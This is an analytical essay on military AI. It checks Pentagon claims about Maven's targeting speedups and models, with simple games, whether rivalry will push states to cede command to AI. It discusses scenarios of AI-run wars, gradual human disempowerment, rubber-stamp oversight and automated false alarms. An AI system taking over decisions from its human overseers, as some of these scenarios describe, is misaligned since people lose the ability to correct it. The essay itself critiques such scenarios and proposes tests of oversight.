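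Critics of military AI also benefit from the same numbers, because a warning about lost human control is more alarming if machines are already in charge. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, which quotes fears that oversight has become a rubber stamp, says AI "seems to be essentially running the show" in Iran. Palantir could use that claim in its marketing. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that such coverage misunderstands how AI contributes to targeting and neglects its use in logistics and training. But its opening calls the first day's tempo "unachievable by humans alone", although the 1991 Gulf War coalition kept up nearly 1,000 strikes a day for six weeks.

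### Twenty people for two thousand

The claim that 20 people now do the targeting work of 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a Georgetown University policy brief on how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise. CSIS took the comparison with the Iraq war cell from this brief, in which Probasco wrote that the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff.

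The comparison includes no figures for targets, time or errors for either cell. Its baseline is also vague. "Benefitted from" suggests that the 2,000 included people elsewhere who supported the Iraq cell, while the 20 exclude Maven's support, which included at least 21 software and AI companies. If the 20 soldiers relied on, say, 380 analysts and engineers outside the room, the reduction in staff would be fivefold instead of a hundredfold.

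The corps matched the older cell at finding, choosing and assigning targets in exercises that ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets. None of them tested the effect on a real enemy. CSIS kept that context when it quoted the passage. Tech Brew, in an article critical of the technology, applied the result to combat, writing that target identification took 2,000 intelligence analysts in 2003 and "apparently" about 20 people in the Iran war.

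### Five times and ten times

The speed multipliers come from one anonymous NGA official quoted in Manson's book. According to CSIS's summary, the official said language models had made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. NGA produced Maven's computer-vision models, so the official was partly assessing the agency's own work.

Lacey's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), the Small Wars Journal article that credits Claude with the tenfold gain, predicts that any military that keeps humans in the loop will lose. It cites the same book but reverses the two figures. Their product is the same, but the error misstates the language model's contribution by a factor of two.

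Multiplying the two gains may be a mistake in any case, because gains multiply only if both tools speed up the same work. Suppose a target takes 100 minutes of searching through images and 100 minutes of reading and paperwork. Computer vision cuts the searching to 10 minutes, and a language model cuts the rest to 20. Multiplying the gains would suggest a fiftyfold speedup, but the total falls from 200 minutes to 30, which is less than sevenfold.

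Manson has also given the figures as capacities, saying the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media (2026). The larger capacity is about 15 times the 340 a day that US forces averaged in Iran, so it describes how many targets a staff could handle rather than how many the force could hit.

The baseline is also unclear. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the war's first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies a limit of about 100 a day. That can't be a limit on strikes, because the 1991 campaign exceeded it. It could be a limit on finding new targets, but then the first day is an odd comparison, because planners had weeks to prepare for it.

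Michael has played down AI's part in choosing targets. He said in June that a specialist group still drew up target lists "independent of AI", and that software helped to decide when to strike and with which weapons. Manson has reported that Maven also helps to find targets, including moving ones. Both accounts could be true of different kinds of target, though after the strike on the school at Minab, Michael had his own reason to say that AI didn't choose targets.

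None of the multipliers measures an effect on the enemy. Manson told Hendrix in April that the first day's 1,000 targets were not necessarily due to AI, and that the United States had not yet achieved its stated aims in Iran. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Jon Bateman, who once worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled how the Pentagon had fallen for body counts in earlier wars.

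### One and a half million users

The 1.5 million users Michael cited were up from 80,000 in December 2025, a 1,775% increase (Rogelberg 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). The department counted the users itself, and its baseline dates from the month it launched its main AI portal, GenAI.mil, when most employees first got easy access. The growth mainly shows that people will use a popular tool when their employer supplies it.

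The accounts differ in their details. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, dated the 80,000 to "a year ago", which in May 2026 meant well before December. Michael spoke of people using AI every day, while CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) counted 1.7 million "active users" in August. CNAS put its figure at just over 42 percent of the defense population, but Michael's smaller figure is 43 percent of the total he used, so they must have divided by different totals, about 4 million and 3.5 million people.

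These figures are about office work, not targeting. Michael said he was talking about "the average employee", and his examples were job descriptions and a report to Congress that would take five hours instead of 200. A fortyfold time saving on a first draft is quite believable, but Rogelberg complains that nobody outside knows whether the work is any good.

At one point in the Iran campaign, daily use of Maven reached about 20 billion tokens, the chunks of text that language models process, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. That total could come from 80,000 people each using 250,000 tokens a day, which Breaking Defense gives as the upper end for a heavy civilian user, or from far fewer software agents rereading long files. Tokens measure how much computing a staff used, and the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what that computing achieved.

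### How much a motive should count

A company that exaggerates may still sell an excellent product. A tenfold gain on one step of targeting is, if anything, modest, because the speedup in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment was far larger.

The trouble with a motivated source is that it would say much the same thing either way. Suppose you think a product has a 50 percent chance of working. Its maker would announce success 95 percent of the time if it worked and 80 percent of the time if it didn't. After the announcement, the chance that it works is

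0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

If you think a product has a 50 percent chance of working, a success report from an independent tester who reports success for 90 percent of products that work and 10 percent of those that don't should raise your estimate to 90 percent. The seller's announcement should barely change it in either direction. By the same logic, statements against the speaker's own interest are stronger evidence, such as Stanley's remark that the Pentagon was not good at tying in its supply chains.

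### Reasons to resist automation

Institutions also have motives to underrate machines. Officers who spent 20 years learning a skill do not welcome software that replaces it, and services promote people who do the work the service admires. For years the US Air Force promoted drone pilots more slowly than pilots of crewed aircraft. Maven at first met so much pushback from the services that its team turned to a commander in Somalia whom a team member already knew. Companies resisted too, with drone makers telling the Pentagon that they had their own algorithms and didn't need Maven's.

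The historian Elting Morison, whom Barrett-Taylor and Wilde quote on military societies built around their weapons, told the classic story of this kind. Around 1900 William Sims, a junior American naval officer, reported that a new British method of aiming guns continuously as the ship rolled was far more accurate. Officials in Washington tested it under conditions that suited the answer they wanted. They used a gun on dry land, where the crew got no help from the ship's motion, and declared the method impossible. Sims wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who put him in charge of target practice, and within a few years American gunnery had improved greatly.

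An officer who will have to answer for a machine's mistakes has good reason to refuse to use it. But automation can also provide what the economist Dan Davies calls an "accountability sink", a process that can be blamed instead of a person, which gives officers a reason to accept it. Which reason is stronger probably depends on whether investigators pursue the people who approved the software.

### What an independent test would measure

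A fair test would give two similar staffs the same raw intelligence, with errors planted in it, and give only one staff the software. The staffs would then switch roles for a second scenario. Suppose 20 of 200 possible targets have records as outdated as the one for Minab. Without the software, a staff processes 40 targets in a day, including four bad ones, and approves two of those four. With it, a staff processes all 200 in a day and approves 12 of the 20 bad ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise a fivefold gain in speed, although wrong approvals had risen sixfold.

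The testers would also count everyone's hours, including those of contractors and analysts in other buildings, and publish the scoring rules before they began. The US military has already done a little of this. It found that, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Tech Brew. The most useful number would be the score for analysts working with Maven, because the military uses it that way.

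Somebody whose budget doesn't depend on the result should run the test. The Pentagon's operational testing office reports to both Congress and the defense secretary, but the secretary cut its staff by about half in 2025. People in industry understand the need for testing. Shawn Venditti of Lockheed Martin told the Hudson audience that the team on a DARPA program for adapting to enemy radar worked on algorithms for about two years before realizing it also had to work out how to evaluate them.

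Wartime records could supply some of the evidence. Manson wants the military to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources it uses to check each target. Maven tags its data, so the Pentagon may be able to calculate averages without revealing any particular target. Effects on the enemy are harder to isolate, because commanders change many things at once. The military could give an upgrade to some headquarters a month before others on the same front, then compare what the enemy could still do in each sector.

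## Does competition still push militaries to cede control to AI?

A government could wait for tests like these before deciding how much to automate, but it probably won't if it thinks a rival is about to automate first. According to the competitive-pressure argument, rivalry will push states to give AI more control than they would otherwise choose. This argument is broader than the overload argument because it applies even if staffs aren't overwhelmed. A state might cede control because a machine is slightly better than its generals, or because its leaders fear that it is.

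### Competition as a filter

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that competition pushes societies to adopt new technologies. Historians of technology often say that a technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe responds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". People can choose locally what to build, but any way of life needs resources and has to survive its neighbors. If one group gains an edge from a technology, the others must copy it or lose resources to that group. Groups usually don't have to fight, because leaders anticipate the outcome and act beforehand.

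His main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shogunate gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, though historians dispute how completely Japan gave guns up. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. Within 15 years Japan had a new government that began copying Western industry and weapons.

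Competition overrode Japan's preferences, but only after some 200 years. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan and a country on the Asian steppes would have had much less freedom. Nuclear weapons may protect some states in a similar way today, since a nuclear power can lose a battle far from home without being invaded. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot, although warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics. Milner and Solstad likewise argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that the pressure to do so depends on how competitive the international system is.

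Japan adopted steamships but put Japanese captains in charge of them. Competition spreads whatever works, but we can't use Dafoe's mechanism to predict whether AI will work better with or without a general in charge.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a loop in which AI speeds up war and faster war makes AI more necessary, until people can no longer follow the battle and must hand over the decisions to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They expect states that rely on humans for defense, economic development or regulation to fall behind states that give AI more power.

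For rivalry to take command away from people, and not merely spread AI, four things have to be true:

1. Ceding control brings a large advantage.
2. A force can't get most of that advantage by giving the same software to human commanders.
3. Rivals can see the advantage, or at least believe in it.
4. Rivals can't reliably agree to hold back.

The advantage of ceding control to AI is harder to see than the advantage of steam was in 1853, when anyone on the shore could watch Perry's ships move upwind without sails. Outsiders can't see whether a program waits for human approval. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* recounts a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which the US Navy programmed its ships during the Cuban missile crisis to fire automatically at any Soviet ship that broke the blockade. This might have deterred the Soviets,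 but only if they believed the Americans weren't bluffing.

A state that keeps people in command can't easily prove that it does. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check. An agreement on other weapons would be harder to write. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026), people cannot even agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

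### A game with two states

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to automate command. A state that automates alone gains an advantage v, and its rival loses the same amount. Automating also reduces a state's payoff by c because of errors and lost control. If both automate, their advantages cancel out. The table shows the payoffs for one of the states.

| | Rival keeps human command | Rival automates |
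|---|---|---|
| Keep human command | 0 | −v |
| Automate | v − c | −c |

If the rival keeps human command, automating is better when v − c > 0. If the rival automates, automating is better when −c > −v. Both conditions come down to

v > c

When v exceeds c, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by automating whatever the other does, but both then end up with −c, which is worse than the zero they would get if neither automated. If v is 10 and c is 4, each loses 4. If v is only 3 and c is still 4, both states keep people in command without a treaty.

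Here v is the gain from removing people, which can be much smaller than the gain from using AI. If planning software makes a force 50 percent more effective, and removing human approval adds another 2 percent, only the 2 percent counts toward v.

Most of the skeptics' claims are reasons to think v is small. A force waiting for missiles gains little by deciding sooner, and taking two minutes to check a strike against a bunker loses almost nothing. Unit boundaries and mission command let people run forces that would otherwise overwhelm them. Jamming keeps a central program from using its speed. Other claims are reasons to think c is higher, such as the danger that every headquarters will share the same software flaw.

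The model is probably too kind to automation in treating c as the same whether one state automates or both do. Suppose each automated system has a one in 1,000 chance per day of mistaking something for an attack. With one such system, the chance of a false alarm within a year is about 31 percent. With two, it is

1 − 0.999⁷³⁰ ≈ 52%

There is also nobody on either side to catch the mistake. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a warning that the United States had launched missiles and correctly judged it false. If c is below v for one automated state but above v for two, each state would want to be the only one to automate. A government might then hold back because its rival had automated, though few leaders would want to explain that to voters.

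### When belief is enough

Leaders have to act on the v they expect. Suppose they think there is a 70 percent chance that v is 1 and a 30 percent chance that it is 12. The average is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 12 = 4.3

With c at 4, they will automate, even though they think it will most likely be a mistake. Skeptics therefore have to show that a large v is very unlikely, not just that v is probably small.

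Expectations about the rival matter too if falling behind would hurt more than going first would help. Let G be the gain from automating alone, L the loss from being the only state that didn't, and p the chance that the rival automates. Automating is then worthwhile if

(1 − p)G + pL > c

With G at 2, L at 10 and c at 4, the threshold for p is 25 percent. Neither state wants to automate for its own sake, but each will if it thinks the chance that the other will automate is higher than that, perhaps because the rival's generals believe a vendor's claims. Below 25 percent, both keep people in command, so reassurance can work in this version of the game. A state would have no reason to follow its rival if it was confident that L was small, for example because it thought the rival was handing its army to a bad planner.

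Officials may well overestimate v. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists three reasons besides the incentives of sellers and program managers: the planning fallacy (people's tendency to expect projects to go faster and more smoothly than they do), a preference for confirming evidence, and the US military's "can-do" culture.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* has a starker example of how expectations drive the choice. Leaders might estimate that giving weapons more autonomy brings a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back brings a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Let X be how bad it would be to lose control and D how bad it would be to lose the war. Suppose also that automating would still leave a 45 percent chance of defeat. The leaders will automate if

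0.10X + 0.45D < 0.99D, or X < 5.4D

They will take the gamble unless they think losing control is more than 5.4 times as bad as defeat. If holding back means a 50 percent chance of defeat instead of 99, the threshold drops to 0.5, and they will take the gamble only if they think losing control is less than half as bad as defeat. The result depends almost entirely on the 99 percent figure, which skeptics dispute.

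### Speed as official policy

American officials already describe military AI as a race. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that says "speed wins" and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). A few days later, according to the Lowy Institute, he praised Elon Musk's advice to "accelerate like hell". Hegseth wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

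Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, similarly said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). The Air Force and Space Force wrote their own AI strategies around Hegseth's priority (Space Force, *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*). In June, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Elise Annett, in a commentary for the US National Defense University, expects differences in decision-making speed to be decisive and observes that the emphasis on speed pushes multinational norms into the background.

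These statements are about how fast to adopt AI, and none of them requires commanders to give up decisions. Hegseth's sentence is also ambiguous because he doesn't define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for whether a system pursues the aims its designers intended, but he could have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. A Chinese planner is unlikely to read the memo so charitably, and has good reason after reading it to raise p, the estimated chance that the United States will automate.

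### Lacey's forecast

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, thinks the competitive pressure to cede control to AI will soon be overwhelming. He forecasts that in wars after 2030, AI will entirely control at least the early, decisive battles. He expects any force that keeps people in the loop to lose, as will one that keeps them "on the loop", supervising with the power to step in. The forecast depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do. He expects AGI by 2035 even if he doubles the most pessimistic timeline he considers, and he thinks a version specialized for war could come much sooner.

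In his scenario, software agents attack and defend computer networks and satellites within seconds. Thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, then probe the whole battlefield. Some drones are sent only to be shot down while reporting what hit them. Millions more then attack the targets the swarms found and clear corridors for missiles and aircraft.

Command agents travel with the swarms in case communications fail, and agents with more authority can overrule them. If a swarm of 10,000 drones loses 1,000 at the first of its ten targets, an agent reassigns some of the rest. If losses in the Taiwan Strait are too heavy, agents higher up can bring in forces from other regions, or abandon the strait and look for better opportunities elsewhere. The systems also reprogram themselves as they learn what works, and by the end of the first day they might be ten times better at fighting. A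 side that pauses for human approval would fall behind in fighting and learning.

This answers several skeptical points. Jamming matters less if the swarms carry their own commanders. Some analysts cite friction and bottlenecks, but Lacey replies that people raised the same objections to earlier forecasts of AI progress, and that those forecasts have been remarkably accurate so far. He doesn't expect a shortage of drones either, because Ukraine makes eight million a year with an economy 1/125 the size of America's. People even keep a kind of command, because the agents follow a "commander's intent", which Lacey calls humanity's last order. Officers and AI write it together and test it in thousands of simulations before the war.

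Lacey is right that skeptics shouldn't count on AI progress stalling, but we can't infer much about factory output from accurate forecasts about software. The United States could match Ukraine, in proportion to its economy, by making a billion drones a year, but the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program is meant to field only about 450 a day. Building four million drones would take 24 years at that pace and six months at Ukraine's. Even then, most small drones fly only about 20 miles, and the Taiwan Strait is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest. The war Lacey describes therefore requires an industrial mobilization as well as AGI. He concedes that attrition could use up both sides' drones and missiles before either wins, that AGI may prove brittle in new situations, and that soldiers will still have to hold ground.

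Whether a human pause is fatal also depends on the decision. A swarm choosing which radar to hit next can't wait for a colonel's approval, but a president could take ten minutes to decide whether to abandon the Taiwan Strait. Ships leaving for a region 1,000 nautical miles away at 20 knots need 50 hours to get there, so those ten minutes would lengthen the move by about a third of 1 percent. The swarms can keep fighting under their existing orders in the meantime. Decisions with the largest political consequences tend to take the longest to carry out, so human approval adds proportionally the least delay where it matters most. Nuclear war is the exception, because a leader may have only minutes to decide.

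Lacey wants people to keep the decision to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. But he also wants military systems to defend themselves without authorization if an enemy attacks. Software would then have to judge whether an enemy had attacked, and in his scenario the defense of friendly networks and massive attacks on enemy ones begin in the same few seconds. A false alarm could therefore start a war before any person decided to.

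The last order has a similar weakness. Lacey expects it to be tens of thousands of pages long. At two minutes a page, reading 30,000 pages takes 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, and the order would keep changing as new systems and simulations came in. No commander could know everything in it. The software that helped draft it might therefore make many of the real choices about priorities and acceptable deaths, years before the war.

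### If AI also runs supply and production

Judging by StrategyPage's *Book Review* of *AI, Automation, and War*, the sociologist Anthony King holds that computers are good only at processing data quickly, and that people must supply the judgment to make sense of it. That claim has aged badly, since AI agents now do a good deal of that work. The review also notes his point that autonomous machines need a lot of logistical support, which still holds because drones need batteries however smart their software is.

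However, the supply argument could eventually weaken the skeptics' case. In the earlier example, staffs could approve 1,000 targets a day but the force could strike only 400, so removing human approval would have gained nothing. If AI planned the transport and ran the factories so well that the force could carry out 5,000 strikes a day, approval would become the bottleneck. Removing it would then allow five times as many strikes, so AI that solves the supply problem raises v.

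The force could also add officers. If an approval takes five minutes, one officer can handle 96 in an eight-hour shift, so 5,000 a day would require 53 officers. A large military could easily assign that many. A million approvals a day would require more than 10,000, so the kind of war Lacey imagines could make individual approval impractical. Commanders would then have to approve whole swarms at a time, with limits on where they may go and what they may hit.

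The argument from hierarchy may also weaken. Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, argued on 80,000 Hours that armies are organized into squads, companies and battalions mainly because of the limits of human cognition. Software without those limits could direct 10,000 units at once. The skeptics are still partly right, because a unit can often ignore another one 50 kilometers away no matter who is in command. But where distant units do affect each other, better AI could find combinations that commanders in a hierarchy would miss.

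No improvement in software will end disputes about aims and responsibility, but these disputes affect c, and a frightened government may accept a high c if it believes that v is higher. This is a problem for skeptics, because competition can override the objections most likely to outlast better AI.

### Automation in a few places

States might cede control only where seconds count. Missile defense is the obvious case. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that defending computer networks is another. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker that measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it. That time fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projection is one minute by 2028. Defenders who have a day can spend an hour on human review, but a minute would leave no time for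 it.

The piece's claim is narrow and mostly persuasive. People would stay in charge of most planning, intelligence and logistics. The piece sharply distinguishes patching an isolated computer from killing someone, partly because people can undo a bad patch. It is less persuasive in warning that America's adversaries are moving toward machine speed faster than the United States is. Its evidence is about how quickly hackers exploit flaws, which reveals little about how a rival's generals make decisions.

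Automation could also spread from these places. An automatic missile defense needs fewer interceptors if it can also destroy the launchers, but those are usually on another country's territory. A government that allowed the system to fire at the launchers would have automated the decision to strike that country.

### Pressures other than coordination

Militaries may cede control even if the overload argument is wrong. Crews are expensive and take time to train, and jamming makes remote control unreliable. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that autonomous weapons avoid both problems and also spare leaders the political damage they suffer when soldiers die. These are mostly reasons to automate individual weapons rather than command, though cutting headquarters staff also saves money.

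Kulveit and colleagues describe another motive, which doesn't require a foreign rival. Human officials can build up their own power or defy their superiors, and soldiers can refuse orders or let a government fall. AI systems would do none of this if their owners controlled them. A ruler who fears their own generals more than foreign enemies might therefore automate command even if the army fought worse as a result. The skeptics' points about speed, supply and friction wouldn't discourage such a ruler. Citizens would lose one of the oldest checks on a government, its need for other people to carry out its violence.

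### Ceding control without deciding to

Militaries could also lose control without choosing to automate anything. In Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*, Anisha Mohammed argues that once software produces confident recommendations quickly, disagreement starts to look reckless and delay incompetent. Commanders keep their formal authority but find it harder to use. If a headquarters shortened its checks by 10 percent a year, hardly anyone would notice, but after ten years the checks would take only 35 percent of the original time.

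Two changes could speed up this process, and one is a loss of skill. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people invest less in training for jobs they expect machines to take over. In a military, this would raise v by making the human alternative worse. Suppose automated command scores 100 on some measure of performance and a skilled staff with the same software scores 95. If c is 8, the gap of 5 doesn't justify automating. If the staff's skills decline until it scores 85, the gap grows to 15, and automating looks sensible even though the software hasn't improved.

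The checks can also become a formality. The Cipher Brief compares rubber-stamped targeting to a Microsoft program for maintaining US government cloud systems, in which Americans were hired to enter changes for engineers in China and often didn't understand what they were entering. A check like this delays a strike without making it safer. Once officers realize this, removing the check seems harmless, and even a tiny v is enough to justify it. Hill and Gerras (War Room, 2026) expect machine-speed systems to cancel out whatever modest advantages people have in making decisions.

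A skeptic might answer that none of this is inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption looks fairly safe for now, and officers could come to depend on software even if it never improved. Mohammed's own remedies are more useful. She suggests compulsory human review before a conflict escalates, built-in delays for the riskiest decisions, and independent teams that challenge the software's recommendations. A military that believes v is large will consider these measures too risky, but if the skeptics are right that v is usually small, the risk is usually acceptable.

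### What each side should expect to see

| Where to look | If competition is forcing people out of command | If the skeptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises in which both sides have the same software | Forces without human approval win by a wide and growing margin | The margin is small outside missile and network defense |
| Wartime records | Many targets escape while officers are deciding | Shortages, bad data and jamming lose more of them |
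| A state that is losing a war | It lets software set aims and priorities | It automates weapons and staff work, and people still set the aims |
| Much larger drone production | Militaries drop human approval | They add officers, or approve groups of drones within tight limits |

Ukraine is the closest thing to a test so far. It has been fighting for survival since 2022, so its leaders should be willing to accept a high c. It has automated the last stage of many drone attacks, but people still plan its operations. This favors the skeptics, although for part of the war software wasn't good enough to plan much.

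The next American evidence may come from the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed as the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Skeptics should expect its rules to let software match drones to tasks and carry out single engagements. If the rules also let software set a region's priorities for days at a time, and this improves the command's performance in exercises, skeptics will have to raise their estimate of v.

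A gradual loss of control wouldn't show up in the rules. If officers override the software less often, they may have become careless, or the software may have improved. Testing them with planted errors every few years could show which. If officers caught 18 of 20 planted errors in 2027 and only six of 20 in 2030, they would have lost much of their control over targeting, even if every strike still needed a human signature.
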